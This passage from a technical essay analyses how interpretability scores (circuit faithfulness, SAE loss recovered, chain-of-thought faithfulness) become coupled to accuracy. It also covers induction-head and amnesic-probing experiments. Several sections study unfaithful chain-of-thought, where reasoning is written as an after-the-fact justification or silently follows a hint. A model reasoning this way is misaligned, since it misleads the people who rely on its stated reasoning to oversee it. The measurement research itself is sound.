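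Here $B$ is the full model's score on the task, $C$ is the circuit's score when everything outside it is ablated, and $A$ is the baseline score when every component is ablated. Mueller and colleagues prefer this ratio to a simple difference because 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's performance above the baseline, and 1 means it matches the full model. They measure performance by how strongly the model prefers the right answer to an alternative, but the arithmetic is the same for accuracy.

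Suppose $B = 0.90$, $C = 0.74$ and $A = 0.10$, which gives $F = 0.64/0.80 = 0.80$. The researcher then ablates one component and measures $A$, $B$ and $C$ again with the same replacement values. $A$ stays the same because that measurement already ablates every component. The effect on $B$ and $C$ depends on where the component is.

If the component is outside the circuit, $C$ stays the same too, because testing the circuit already ablates that component. Only $B$ can change. If $B$ falls to 0.74, $F$ rises to 1, and the circuit looks like a perfect explanation even though it works no better than before.

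If the component is inside the circuit, both $B$ and $C$ can fall. If each falls by 0.24, then $F = 0.40/0.56 = 0.71$, so accuracy and faithfulness have fallen together. Faithfulness falls only because the performance that the circuit fails to explain, $B - C$, is still 0.16 and is now a larger share of the smaller $B$.

| | Full model ($B$) | Circuit ($C$) | Gap ($B - C$) | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
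| Before the ablation | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Both fall by 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Only the full model falls | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both lose 30% of their lead over $A$ | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

For the general condition, let $b$ and $c$ be the amounts by which $B$ and $C$ fall, and suppose $B$ stays above $A$. Faithfulness falls when

$$\frac{C - A - c}{B - A - b} < \frac{C - A}{B - A}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad c > F\,b.$$

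In words, $F$ falls whenever the circuit loses more than $F$ times what the full model loses. In the example, $B$ fell by 0.24, so any fall in $C$ of more than 0.192 would have been enough. Equal falls always meet the condition when $F$ is below 1. If both scores fall by $d$, faithfulness drops by

$$(1 - F)\,\frac{d}{B - A - d}.$$

So the effect is small for a circuit that was nearly perfect to begin with, but it grows quickly as the model's performance approaches the baseline.

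This can make a circuit look better supported than it is. When a researcher ablates components one at a time, the formula makes faithfulness rise for any component outside the circuit whose removal hurts the full model, whichever components the researcher put in the circuit. If faithfulness also falls for components inside the circuit, the two results together can look like evidence that the explanation depends on exactly the right parts.

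A scatter plot would have the same problem. If four ablations lower both $B$ and $C$ by 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32, faithfulness falls to 0.78, 0.75, 0.71 and 0.67. Accuracy and faithfulness would then be perfectly rank-correlated, even though the unexplained gap stays the same.

The formula also shows how much of a given fall needs another explanation. In the opening example, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.70 and the explanation score from 0.80 to 0.60. If that score is $F$ and $A = 0.10$, the fall in accuracy alone would have lowered it to 0.73, with the gap unchanged at 0.16. The rest of the fall, to 0.60, came from the gap widening to 0.24. This widening is a real change in how well the circuit matches the model, but it accounts for only about two thirds of the reported drop.

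#### Unstable ratios

Some papers use a baseline that an ablation can change. In the version that Wu and Barez (2025) describe in *Query Circuits*, $A$ is the full model's score on an altered prompt that lacks the key information. If ablating the component lowers that score by $a$, the condition becomes

$$c > F\,b + (1 - F)\,a.$$

Wu and Barez applied this ratio to single multiple-choice questions about marketing, using a small Llama model. They scored performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. For three questions and circuits, faithfulness was 2.15, 1.32 and −1.57, although researchers usually read it as a share between 0 and 1.

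The faithfulness score of 1.32 is especially misleading. The model scored 0.17 on the original question and 0.39 on the altered one, so the denominator was negative. The circuit scored only 0.09, worse than the model on either version, but the 1.32 suggests it recovered more than all of the model's performance. For the question with a faithfulness of 2.15, the model's two scores were only 0.12 apart, so a moderate difference between circuit and model produced a large ratio.

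An ablation can make an ordinary experiment less stable in the same way. With $B = 0.90$ and $A = 0.10$, an error of 0.01 in $C$ changes $F$ by about 0.01. If an ablation lowers $B$ to 0.14, the same error changes $F$ by 0.25.

Wu and Barez propose a replacement that always stays between 0 and 1:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{B - C}{B - A}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

This prevents absurd values but still divides by $B - A$. The resulting score equals $F$ whenever $C$ lies between $A$ and $B$, so it also drops from 0.80 to 0.71 in the example with equal falls. Mueller and colleagues' circuit–model distance also depends on $B - A$, because it averages $|1 - F|$ over circuits of many sizes. If an ablation shrinks $B - A$ from 0.80 to 0.56 and leaves every gap unchanged, the distance increases by 43%.

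#### Reporting the terms separately

A simple remedy is to report $A$, $B$ and $C$ alongside any ratio. Researchers can also use a measure with no denominator. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) scores faithfulness as the average difference between the model's and the circuit's performance on each example, or as the KL divergence between their predictions, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. When the scores fall equally, the difference in average scores stays at 0.16, so the artificial drop disappears.

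A difference still depends on $B$, though. When only the full model gets worse, the gap closes from 0.16 to zero, and the circuit again seems to have improved. The researcher has to look at $B$ and $C$ separately to see that it hasn't.

The measurements before and after the ablation also need to use the same method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, apparently reasonable changes in how researchers ablate the model outside the circuit often produce significantly different faithfulness scores. A change of method between the two measurements could therefore look like an effect of the ablation.

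### Loss recovered

The same ratio appears under another name in research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the usual tool for breaking activations into features. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions at a time from a dictionary of thousands. To check how much the rebuilt version preserves, they insert it into the model in place of the original activations and measure the loss (which is lower for better predictions):

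$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the rebuilt activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with zeros in their place. If we use minus the loss as the score, loss recovered equals $F$, with the SAE version of the model in place of the circuit. If $L_{\text{zero}}$ stays the same, loss recovered therefore falls whenever an ablation raises $L_{\text{SAE}}$ by more than $F$ times the increase in $L_{\text{model}}$.

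$L_{\text{zero}}$ stays the same if the SAE reconstructs the whole residual stream at some layer and the ablated component is in an earlier one, because zeroing the stream erases whatever that component wrote. Ablating a later component can change $L_{\text{zero}}$. Some researchers use a different baseline, the loss when they pair the model's predictions with the wrong answers. That loss depends on how confident the model is, so an ablation can change all three terms.

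Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the SAE is 3.4 and the loss with zeros is 7.0. Loss recovered is then $3.6/4.0 = 90\%$. If an ablation raises the first two losses by 1.0 each, loss recovered falls to $2.6/3.0 = 87\%$. The SAE adds 0.4 to the loss in both cases, so it has not become a worse substitute for the model's activations. The calculation links the two scores fairly weakly here because loss recovered started close to 1, and a fall from 90% to 60% would need another cause.

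The choice of zero as a baseline matters more. Li and Janson showed that replacing activations with zero can raise the loss far more than replacing them with the best constant, which inflates the denominator. If the best constant gave a loss of 5.0 instead of 7.0, the same SAE would recover only $1.6/2.0 = 80\%$.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out that loss recovered makes no sense for the SAEs they trained on transformers with random weights. A random model predicts very badly with or without the SAE, so there is almost no performance to recover and the metric's denominator is close to zero. An ablation that destroys most of a trained model's ability would create a similar problem.

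A similar remedy is to report the extra loss that the SAE causes, $L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}$, before and after the ablation. In the example, the extra loss is 0.4 both times.

### When both scores depend on the same answers

A score for written reasoning can be linked to accuracy even when the two formulas have no term in common. To find out whether a model relies on its chain of thought, researchers can ask it the same questions with and without the reasoning and count how often the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues used this measure in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They argued that if the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the reasoning, which may be a justification written after the fact.

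Call the share of changed answers $D$, and suppose each question has one right answer. Let $u$ be the share of questions where the chain of thought turns a wrong answer into the right one, $v$ the share where it does the reverse, and $w$ the share where it replaces one wrong answer with another. Then

$$D = u + v + w, \qquad \text{accuracy with reasoning} - \text{accuracy without} = u - v,$$
$$\text{and since no share is negative,} \qquad D \;\geq\; |u - v|.$$

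So this kind of faithfulness is always at least the difference between the two accuracies. A model that gets 90% right with a chain of thought and 50% without one must score at least 0.40, regardless of what the reasoning contains.

$D$ also can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, because the answer doesn't change when the model is right both times. A model that gets 95% right with reasoning and 93% without must score between 0.02 and 0.12, so it can't get a high faithfulness score however closely its written reasoning matches its computation.

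These limits can make both scores fall together. Suppose the chain of thought only ever corrects mistakes, and an ablation lowers accuracy with reasoning from 90% to 70% while accuracy without it stays at 50%. Faithfulness then falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The model gains less from its reasoning than before, but we can't tell from this whether the reasoning has become a worse account of how the model reaches its answers.

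The coupling can also let faithfulness rise sharply as the model gets worse. If an ablation lowers the two accuracies from 95% and 93% to 70% and 68%, the upper limit on faithfulness rises from 0.12 to 0.62, because there are many more wrong answers to change.

#### Evidence from comparisons of models

Lanham and colleagues applied the measure to a family of Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Faithfulness increased up to 13 billion parameters and then declined. They took this to mean that models seem to produce faithful reasoning only at a certain level of capability on a task, and not above it.

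Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three families of openly available models. They found a similar pattern in one family, Pythia DPO, although faithfulness peaked at about 1 billion parameters. They also found that the measure counts some small models as unfaithful even though they may not be reasoning at all. These models choose the same letter regardless of the question, so their answers rarely change.

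To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without a chain of thought, shuffling the answer options the second time. They then divided the original score by the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter again:

$$\text{normalised unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}$$

The correction removed most of the apparent unfaithfulness of the weakest models, but it also revealed that more accurate models appeared less faithful. Across models and benchmarks, accuracy had a strong linear relationship with the normalised score ($R^2 = 0.740$) but almost none with the original score ($R^2 = 0.025$).

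The formula suggests one reason the scores could fall together. On a test with four options per question, two models whose answers never change when they reason can get different normalised scores. A model that always chooses A keeps the same letter when the options are shuffled, so it scores $1/1 = 1$. A model that always knows the right answer keeps the same letter only when the right option lands in the same position, about a quarter of the time, so it scores $1/0.25 = 4$. The correction therefore removes one kind of coupling but introduces another, because it divides by a number that tends to get smaller as models get better at the task.

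Bentham and colleagues reject the conclusion that greater accuracy makes a model's reasoning less faithful. They suggest that more capable models may already have the relevant information in their weights and reach the same answer without writing out the steps. They advise against measuring faithfulness by the rate of changed answers. This advice makes arithmetic sense, because a model that rarely makes mistakes has few answers left to change.

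#### Evidence from individual answers

More recent work has tested whether faithfulness measures can identify individual cases of unfaithful reasoning. This requires examples with independent labels, and *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides them. Two experts judged over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. They marked reasoning as unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer the model had already reached, or if its steps had no real connection to the question or the answer.

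*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures with these labels. It reports AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random unfaithful example above a random faithful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

Predicting that an example was unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, and none of the purpose-built metrics did better. Wrong answers made up 39% of the labelled examples but 69% of the unfaithful ones, so a metric could look useful just by detecting mistakes.

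Angdembay and colleagues therefore tested right and wrong answers separately. On right answers, the better metrics reached 0.63–0.67, though some did so only when the researchers reversed the metric's intended direction. On wrong answers, the researchers couldn't detect better-than-chance performance from any metric. The samples were small, so a modest effect remains possible.

A language model prompted to judge the reasoning did better, with an AUROC of 0.782 overall, 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. Since every answer in the last group was wrong, that result shows that the judge was doing more than detecting wrong answers.

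One metric pointed in the wrong direction, with an AUROC of 0.349. It removes each reasoning step in turn and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes, on the assumption that faithful reasoning contains steps the answer depends on. Among right answers, faithful reasoning scored 0.230 on average, while reasoning that the experts considered a justification after the fact scored 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues think that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing. This is much the same difficulty that Bentham and colleagues identified, because the metric penalises a model for being able to answer without the written steps.

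There is some doubt about how strongly unfaithfulness is tied to wrong answers. The experts could probably see whether an answer was right, which may have affected their labels. The published counts also disagree. Angdembay and colleagues get their 69% from the released data, but Shen and colleagues report 204 unfaithful examples with wrong answers and 185 with right ones, or 52% wrong. If the link is weaker, accuracy would explain less of the metrics' overall results, but the metrics would still perform poorly on wrong answers.

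#### Accuracy and faithfulness can come apart

Accuracy and faithfulness are still different things. On the mathematics questions in *FaithCoT-Bench*, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than LLaMA3.1-8B (88.6% against 75.3%), but its reasoning was also unfaithful more often (26.0% against 22.0%). Shen and colleagues also counted 189 wrong answers with faithful reasoning, which can show exactly where the model made its mistake.

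*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on comparing two accuracies. Young gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint changed a model's answer, a judge checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. QwQ-32B was 79.0% accurate without hints and acknowledged them in 56.3% of these cases. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think was less accurate, at 73.3%, but acknowledged them in 81.0%. The size of this gap depends on the judge. With Young's other classifier, the rates were 66.5% for QwQ and 71.9% for OLMo.

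Across all 12 models, accuracy and acknowledgement still have a correlation of about 0.69, so the more accurate models tend to look more faithful. Bentham and colleagues found the opposite. The formula for acknowledgement doesn't force the positive correlation, so it may reflect something real about the models, such as how their developers trained them. But the change of sign shows that conclusions about capability and faithfulness depend heavily on which measure a researcher chooses.

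The simplest way to reduce this coupling in an ablation is to compare explanation scores only on questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the ablation. If the score still falls, the change from right to wrong answers can't be the reason. These questions tend to be the easier ones, so the result may not apply to the rest. For measures based on changed answers, it also helps to report $u$, $v$ and $w$ separately. A fall in $u$ alone means that the reasoning corrects fewer mistakes, which is mainly a finding about capability.

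### When the score hardly depends on what the model learned

An explanation score with no arithmetical link to accuracy may still mostly measure something other than the model's mechanism. Random networks are a useful test of this. They have learned nothing, so a score meant to detect learned computation should be much lower for them than for trained networks.

Heap and colleagues ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each normal model and on versions with random weights. They scored the labels of 100 features from each SAE by how well a language model could use each label to pick out the examples with the right tokens marked.

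In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, and in the largest model they overlapped across the layers. But the scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

That control suggests why random networks score so well. Normally, a word such as "dog" enters the network as the same vector each time. Even random weights process identical inputs consistently, so an SAE can find a feature that activates mainly on "dog", and a language model can easily describe it. The label is accurate, but it describes a regularity in the text rather than something the network learned to compute. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features would.

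In smaller Pythia models, however, the random versions scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of one-layer transformers in which automated scores separated trained from random models well, and a chess study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models. They claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs have learned something from a trained transformer, not that SAEs learn nothing from one.

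#### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact but randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the rebuilt activations. In one baseline they fixed the decoder at random directions, and in another they fixed the encoder at random weights. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, they let the decoder's directions change but kept each one close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

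In the main experiments on Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs, which seems to count against the usual metrics. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs. On a test of whether single features identify concepts such as sentiment, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. On a test of whether editing features changes one fact without affecting others, they scored slightly higher than the trained SAEs, 0.73 compared with 0.72.

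But the closest matches mostly came from the soft-frozen baseline, which is only partly random. Its encoder trained normally, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. That is a lot of freedom in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The more strictly random versions usually did worse. In one comparison, a fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations and the soft-frozen version explained 79%, but the version with a fixed decoder explained only 58% and the one with a fixed encoder 60%. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. On the editing test, a fixed decoder scored 0.57–0.62. The single-feature test was the least discriminating, since an SAE with a fixed random decoder matched the trained one at 0.70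 in one setting. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues make a stronger case against explained variance with artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones each SAE found. In the more realistic of two settings, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth 43%. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the features that produced the data.

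#### Reading a fall in an insensitive score

An insensitive score, one that hardly changes even when a network has learned nothing, can still fall for other reasons and so produce a joint drop. This makes the fall difficult to interpret.

Suppose a feature-label score is 0.80 for a trained model and 0.76 for the same model with random weights. Training then accounts for only 0.04 of the score. If ablating one head lowers the trained model's score to 0.60, the fall of 0.20 is five times what training added, so the loss of a learned mechanism probably doesn't explain all of it. The ablation may also have produced unusual activations that the SAE can't represent well.

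The comparison isn't exact. Heap and colleagues trained new SAEs for their random models, while a researcher who ablates a head will usually keep the old SAE and its labels, which may no longer fit. The researcher can test this by training a new SAE on the ablated model and writing new labels. If the score returns to 0.80, the original fall showed only that the old descriptions no longer applied. If it stays at 0.60, the ablated model is harder to describe by this method, but that doesn't show that the fall is related to the task.

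## What have interpretability experiments found when the two scores were separated?

To find out whether capability and interpretability scores are connected, researchers have to change one, or hold it fixed, and see whether the other changes. They have done this for induction heads, linguistic information in BERT, neurons that respond to one class of image, and models whose weights are mostly zero. Some of these experiments supported a link and others didn't. For induction heads, the result depended on which capability the researchers measured.

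### Induction heads: two scores that rise together

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning, even in large models. Their interpretability metric was the prefix-matching score, which tests for the induction pattern in a head's attention. Their capability metric was the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and 500th tokens, or in terms of the average loss $L$:

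$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

(Olsson and colleagues subtract the other way round. With the sign used here, higher is better.)

The researchers analysed 34 models during training. In models with more than one layer, heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same short period in which the in-context learning score jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability that a model gives the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. The jump never occurred in ordinary one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, but it did occur in one-layer models with the altered architecture mentioned in the first section, which can form them.

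The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is much stronger for small models. The ablations covered models with up to six layers. In those without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads, and the researchers could also work out from the weights how the heads operate. That comes close to claim 4, that the component carries the mechanism described. For the larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, the researchers had no full set of ablations and only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. Two scores rising together across those snapshots doesn't establish even claim 1, that the heads affect performance.

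Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a possible common cause. The jump may happen when a model learns to combine the computations of different layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

After the jump, their capability metric settled at about 0.4 nats in models of every size, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict every position better, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction cancels it out. Since the metric barely distinguishes small models from large ones, it must miss much of what people usually mean by in-context learning.

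### Ablating induction heads while sparing function-vector heads

In-context learning usually means few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested two kinds of head that might be responsible, induction heads and function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The combined output of function-vector heads represents the task. For example, researchers can extract a function vector from a model that has just seen pairs of antonyms, insert it while the model reads a prompt with no examples, and get the model to produce antonyms.

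To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model worked examples with shuffled answers, which made the examples useless. They then replaced one head's output with its average on proper examples of the task and measured how much this raised the model's output for the right answer. The heads that raised it most got the highest function-vector scores.

The top 2% of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the other five had 5–15%. But the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A researcher who ablates the 10% of heads with the highest induction scores will therefore also remove many of the top function-vector heads, and may attribute the damage to the loss of induction.

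Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads by replacing each one's output with its average. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores lowered few-shot accuracy over 19 tasks more than ablating random heads did. But when they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, ablating induction heads had about the same effect as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy a lot when they spared the top induction heads.

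Earlier studies had not made this separation. For instance, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ablated the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and compared them with random heads from the same layers. That control accounts well for general damage, but it can't separate two functions of the same heads.

Yin and Steinhardt found the opposite ranking on Olsson and colleagues' metric, the in-context learning score. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads lowered this score more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The link between induction heads and in-context learning therefore held on the original metric, but not for few-shot accuracy in the larger models.

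The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. Heads chosen for their effect on a capability are more likely to affect it when ablated. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to choose heads and to test them, which prevents overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage. However, this advantage can't explain why ablating induction heads did no more harm than ablating random ones.

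When removing a group of heads has almost no effect, the reason might be that some of them help and others hurt. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this pattern among candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models. The task was to label pairs of numbers A or B by a hidden rule. In the smallest model, on one type of rule, removing the helpful heads lowered the model's preference for the right label by 0.25 nats, and removing the harmful ones raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together changed it by 0.00.

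Across both types of rule and all three models, removing the harmful heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. These models weren't good at the task (one improved from 54.6% to 61.4% with only two possible answers), so the result may not apply to tasks that a model does well. But some induction heads could easily be harmful too. Even in Şahin and colleagues' normally trained model, 2 of the 10 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the correct token's probability. An average effect close to that of random heads therefore doesn't show that each induction head is irrelevant.

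### Later evidence for induction heads

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on three new models in the 3-billion-parameter class. One was an ordinary 36-layer model. Another started with four layers and grew to 36 by duplicating blocks of layers during training. The third applied one block of eight layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, while the in-context learning score depended more on induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt had found.

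When Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, even though the ablation spared the top function-vector heads. How much a model relies on induction therefore depends partly on how it was built. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers, so the growing process had copied an early mechanism throughout the network.

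*Reading Without a Reader* defends a causal role for induction circuits, and its evidence is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's. It measures capability by the completion of copied sequences, the task that defines an induction head. Ablating the strongest head had a significant effect in two Pythia models and OPT-125m. All three results have a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible in a comparison with 24 random heads. The paper also compared eight models, a small test of claim 5 (that interpretability and capability go together in general). Models with a higher maximum induction score tended to gain more from context, but the correlation of 0.57 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.139).

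*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a genuine joint drop. The model had to infer hidden patterns in sequences. Zeroing "context matching" heads, whose outputs could be used to decode which pattern applied, lowered both the model's prediction accuracy and the accuracy of its induction heads' attention. Ablating the same number of other heads harmed predictions much less, and hardly at all in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

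This is good evidence for claims 1 and 2, that the heads affect both scores, and it makes general damage an unlikely explanation. It also makes claim 3 plausible, since better attention should help prediction, but the context-matching heads could affect predictions in another way.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as induction, since prefix matching tests only for literal repetition. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies "symbolic induction heads", which follow abstract patterns such as ABA, and cites earlier work that found a large overlap between these heads and the ones that produce function vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a function vector raised accuracy without examples from 1% to 86% on the ABA pattern and from 11% to 89% on ABB. With the symbolic induction heads ablated, accuracy with the vector was still 65% on ABA and 89% on ABB, so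 the vector could replace these heads partly for ABA and completely for ABB. If function vectors carry the result of abstract induction, then an ablation that spares function-vector heads also leaves some of the induction intact.

### Training models to copy less, or more

Şahin and colleagues trained an altered model that got no credit for predicting tokens that induction could predict. It kept close to normal accuracy on abstractive tasks (those whose answer isn't in the prompt), even though it had far fewer induction heads. Only 1 of its 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model.

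Olsson and colleagues' case for large models relied on induction heads and in-context learning appearing at the same time in training. In the altered model, induction heads did not suddenly appear, yet abstractive abilities emerged at about the same point in training as in the normal model. Function-vector heads also developed and still mattered for abstractive tasks.

The in-context learning score seemed to get worse during training. But when Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the two models scored about the same, so the standard score had mostly been measuring copying.

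Losing nearly a third of the training signal could have caused some of this by itself, so Şahin and colleagues trained a control model without the signal from the same number of randomly chosen tokens. After 5,000 steps, the control repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the altered one. The choice of tokens clearly mattered, at least in early training, which is all the control covered.

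The exception to the good results was a set of three tasks that involve whole sentences, where the altered model's accuracy was 9.4% and the normal model's was 39.2%. But when the researchers kept the right answer out of the worked examples, the altered model scored 18.1% and the normal model 4.7%. The normal model had apparently been copying many of its answers. The main comparison uses one training run of each kind, although two further runs showed similar trends.

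Sabry and Belz conclude that copying exercises make the induction pattern more visible without making models rely on it more, but the evidence is mixed. In their smallest model, with 130 million parameters, ablating the top induction heads lowered the average score on a set of few-shot tasks by 4.9% after training with forward-copying exercises and by 22.6% after training on natural text only. The smaller drop after copying exercises fits their conclusion, but the measurements are noisy, because ablating random heads raised the natural-text model's score by 17.0%.

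The largest model, with a billion parameters, supports the conclusion less well because the natural-text version was higher on all three measures. It had stronger early induction heads, did better on these tasks and lost more from the ablation (19.5% against 14.5%). Sabry and Belz also chose heads by induction score alone, so some of the losses may come from heads that carry function vectors.

### Amnesic probing: when the fall is built in

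*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested the common assumption that a model uses any property, such as part of speech, that a probe can read from its activations. Elazar and colleagues removed the property from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words.

Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe to predict the property. It then deletes the directions the probe relied on, by multiplying every activation $h$ by a matrix $P$ chosen so that

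$$W P h = 0$$

where $W$ holds the probe's weights. A new probe may still find traces of the property in other directions, so the procedure repeats until a probe can do no better than guessing the commonest label.

The fall in probe accuracy is therefore guaranteed, because the procedure continues until it happens. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) likewise defines a removal as perfect when the probe gives every label equal probability. When both scores fall, we can learn about the model only from the change in word prediction.

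Deleting directions also does general damage, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In the first experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it normally got about 94% right:

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
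| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The two scores separated most clearly for phrase boundaries. A probe could identify them well, and deleting them reduced the probe to chance accuracy, but BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose very slightly. At this point in the network, BERT's predictions didn't seem to depend on them.

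Removing grammatical role, by contrast, lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, but only about 5 of those points are specific to grammatical role. The method deleted 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as its developers do in training, both deletions left the same accuracy, 4.67%. By their own rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses the property. They still list it among the properties that matter for word prediction, which seems too strong.

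The best evidence is for part of speech with 12 types. Deleting it lowered accuracy by about 28 points more than the random control did when BERT could see the word, and by about 21 points more when it couldn't. With the word hidden, accuracy on conjunctions such as "and" fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. This difference makes sense if BERT lost its knowledge of parts of speech, because knowing that the hidden word is a conjunction leaves only a few options, whereas a noun could be any of thousands. The result supports claim 3, that what the score measures helps produce the performance.

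Elazar and colleagues found practically no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its effect on word prediction (about 0.09 in absolute value, p = 0.871). This finding is weaker than it looks because raw accuracy doesn't account for how easy a property is to guess. The probe for names scores 93.5%, but always guessing the most common label scores 86.1%. Ranking the six properties by how far the probe beats guessing gives a correlation of 0.77 from the same figures. Neither correlation is reliable with only six properties, and the phrase-boundary results are a better argument against trusting probes.

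#### Removing too much and removing too little

Later work has tried to delete properties with fewer side effects. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two more precise methods. LEACE, for example, calculates in one step a change that stops linear probes from working while altering the activations as little as possible. In two out of three cases, random deletions hurt the model's main task more than INLP did, so INLP gave no evidence that the model used the property. Random deletions never did more harm than the newer methods. An apparent null result can therefore come from an imprecise removal method, which needs an equally destructive control.

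The opposite problem is that a property may survive an attempt to remove it, because INLP deletes only what a linear probe can find. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) explains that in image classifiers, a concept can become almost unreadable to such a probe while decisions still depend on it. The network may encode the concept nonlinearly or in other units, or may already have used it in later computation.

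In BERT too, later layers seem to have recovered most of the deleted information. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. So unchanged word accuracy after a deletion shows that BERT doesn't need the deleted directions, but it may still use the property in another form.

### Class selectivity: changing the score through training

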